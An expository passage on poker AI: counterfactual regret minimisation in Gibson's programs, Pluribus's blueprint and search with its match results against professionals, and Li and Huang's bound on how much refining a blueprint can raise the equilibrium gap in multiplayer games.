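Each program beat its predecessors overall, but the 2012 program did so with a smaller table in memory than the 2011 one. Gibson used the previous year's match records to score each betting sequence, multiplying how often the program faced it by the size of the pot. The sequences with high scores made up only 0.023% of the total. For these, the program sorted its hands into 840,000 classes in the last betting round, compared with 50 everywhere else. The sampling method also changed that year, so the better division of memory may not explain the whole improvement.

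The 2013 program saved memory by keeping only CFR's latest strategy and discarding the average. This let Gibson solve the largest game in the table on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, whereas his external-sampling program would have needed more than 700.

### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit hold'em, a game in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Pluribus first computes a blueprint strategy, then improves on it during play.

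To make the blueprint manageable, Brown and Sandholm allowed between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and sorted hands into 200 groups in each betting round after the first. They ran Monte Carlo CFR with external sampling, using linear CFR's weights for the first 400 minutes. Later, the program skipped actions with extremely negative regret on 95% of iterations. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

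Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that CFR's average strategy has no proven advantage in a six-player game. They stored a true average only for the first betting round. For later rounds, they saved the current strategy every 200 minutes and averaged these snapshots, which cut memory use by nearly half.

Pluribus normally follows the blueprint in the first betting round. In later rounds, it runs CFR again on the part of the game it has reached, with a finer grouping of hands. Each search takes 1 to 33 seconds on two processors.

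A search early in the hand can't look all the way to the end, so it has to estimate the value of the positions where it stops. A single fixed estimate for each position would cause errors. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose player 1 looks one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will then choose each action a third of the time. Every action appears to be worth 0, so player 1 might always play Rock, and a real opponent would switch to Paper.

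Pluribus avoids this by letting every remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of either folding, calling or raising by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, the version that favours folding folds about 56% of the time. An unbalanced strategy will usually lose to at least one of the four, so the search learns to avoid it.

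The search also needs a probability for each hand the opponents might hold. Pluribus updates these probabilities by assuming that the opponents have played its own strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" search because it can produce very exploitable strategies even in two-player games, although it usually works better in practice than the methods with guarantees.

In tests, Pluribus played against professionals in two formats. In one, it faced five at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know who was in which seat, so they could not team up against the human.

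| Format | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (mbb per hand) | Standard error | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus had no advantage. Both results are statistically significant by this one-sided test, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about $-1$ to 97 mbb in the first format and 3 to 62 in the second. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand and Ferguson 25, and Ferguson's loss alone is small enough that it could be bad luck.

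These figures include a correction for luck, which cuts the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, Brown and Sandholm would have needed roughly 90,000 hands for the same precision. Even with the correction, including 13 extra hands that the professionals happened to play in the first format would raise Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb. Still, luck is unlikely to explain good results in two separate experiments.

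### What the match results measure

Brown and Sandholm wrote that their goal was to beat human players consistently, not to reach any particular kind of equilibrium. The matches are good evidence that Pluribus met that goal, but they don't measure how close it is to equilibrium. The professionals could track each opponent's habits over 12 days, and Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the professionals found no large weakness. An exact best response could still expose one. The rules also forbade collusion, so the matches didn't test Pluribus against opponents who worked together.

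The results also depend on much more than CFR. In two-player limit hold'em, where Gibson could measure exploitability in the full game, one CFR strategy could lose up to 310 mbb per hand, while another computed with a finer grouping of hands, using about 797 million information sets, could lose up to 135. Brown and Sandholm consider their search method, which looks only part of the way ahead, the most important improvement that made six-player poker possible. They did not measure how much each part of Pluribus contributed, because matches against humans are slow, expensive and noisy.

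Poker may also suit CFR because many hands quickly come down to two players, where CFR's theory is strongest. This could help explain why programs play so well without a multiplayer guarantee, though nobody has tested how much it matters. Gibson's theorem that CFR learns to avoid dominated actions probably explains little of their success.

No fictitious play program of similar scale seems to have entered any of these events. Brown and Sandholm note that every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some form of CFR. CFR's victories show that it can produce strong multiplayer programs, but not that fictitious play would have done worse. A fair comparison would give both algorithms the same simplified game, computing time and search method.

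### Refining a blueprint can move it away from equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, a program can refine its blueprint during play in a way that provably never makes it more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, tested refinement in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker.

They computed blueprints of varying quality with CFR, then let one player recalculate its strategy for the rest of the hand while the others kept the blueprint. They called a refinement harmful if it raised the equilibrium gap by more than 0.02 antes. They compared three methods:

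| Refinement method | Harmful in Kuhn | Harmful in Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the other players' blueprint strategies | 80% | 12% |
| Standard two-player method | 29% | 2% |
| Standard method with corrected probabilities for each hand | 20% | 2% |

The best-response method had by far the highest rates and is also the crudest. The standard method lets each opponent either play on or stop and collect what the blueprint would have earned them, which discourages the refined strategy from giving any opponent a better result than before. The corrected version weights each possible hand by the probability that all the players' strategies would lead to it, as Pluribus does.

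The refining player usually earned more against the blueprint opponents. In Kuhn poker, a player refined with the best-response method won an extra 0.016 antes per hand on average, even though the refinement usually moved the strategy profile further from equilibrium.

With two players, the refining player loses whatever the opponent gains, so limiting the opponent's gains is enough for safety. With three players, a refinement can also move money between the other two. In an example from Li and Huang, player 1 can do nothing or transfer 1 from player 2 to player 3. Player 2 can stay and risk that loss, or leave and avoid it. In the blueprint, player 1 does nothing and player 2 stays, so everyone earns 0 and nobody can gain by deviating. If a refinement has player 1 make the transfer, player 1 still earns 0, but player 2 loses 1 and could gain 1 by leaving. The equilibrium gap rises from 0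 to 1.

Li and Huang proved a limit on how much the gap can grow. Write $\sigma^0$ for the blueprint profile and $\sigma^1$ for the profile after player $i$'s refinement. Then

$$\varepsilon(\sigma^1) \le \varepsilon(\sigma^0) + A + \sum_{q \ne i} M_q + e + \Theta.$$

- $A$ is the most that player $i$ could have gained by changing its blueprint strategy in this part of the game, with the others' strategies fixed.
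- $M_q$ measures how much more opponent $q$ could earn here by best-responding to the refined strategy than the blueprint would have given it.
- $e$ is how far the refined strategy falls short of a best response to the other players' blueprint strategies.
- $\Theta$ limits how much the refinement can change the players' total payoff. It is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot.

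In the example, player 3 earns 1 more than before, so $M_3 = 1$. The other terms are zero, and the bound equals the actual increase. Player 2's term is zero because player 2 can still earn 0 by leaving, so checking only the harmed player would miss the problem.

The term $A$ matters even with two players. Suppose player 2 can end the game and win 1 from player 1, or let player 1 choose between winning 1 and winning nothing. In the blueprint, player 2 continues and player 1 declines the win, so either could gain 1 by switching. If player 1 refines its strategy and takes the win, player 2 loses 1 by continuing and could gain 2 by ending the game instead. The gap doubles because player 2's strategy relied on the mistake that player 1 fixed.

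The program can use the bound to check each refinement. It computes a best response for each opponent in the remaining part of the game, and keeps the blueprint if the bound allows the gap to grow by more than the tolerance. In the Kuhn and Leduc experiments, this check rejected every harmful refinement. With the standard method, it accepted 41% of refinements in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the refinement.

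These acceptance rates come from a tighter version of the bound, which also uses how much each player could gain by deviating from the blueprint. A program can calculate this in advance for a small game but not for full-size hold'em. The version without it is also safe but rejects more good refinements. Of 162 refinements in random three-player games, the tighter version accepted 104 and the other accepted 73.

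The tolerance is also large compared with a good blueprint's gap. In Kuhn poker, the worst refinement that passed the check raised the gap by 0.018 antes, at least four times the total gap that CFR left in Abou Risk and Szafron's experiment. A stricter tolerance would prevent increases this large, but when Li and Huang required a bound of zero, the check rejected every refinement in Kuhn poker.

The theorem applies to any blueprint, including one from fictitious play. However, it covers only searches that continue to the end of the hand, and in the first two betting rounds Pluribus often stops searching before then. An opponent's best response there might be a strategy outside the four that Pluribus considers, so the check could underestimate the danger. Li and Huang describe extending the theorem to such searches as the main open problem.
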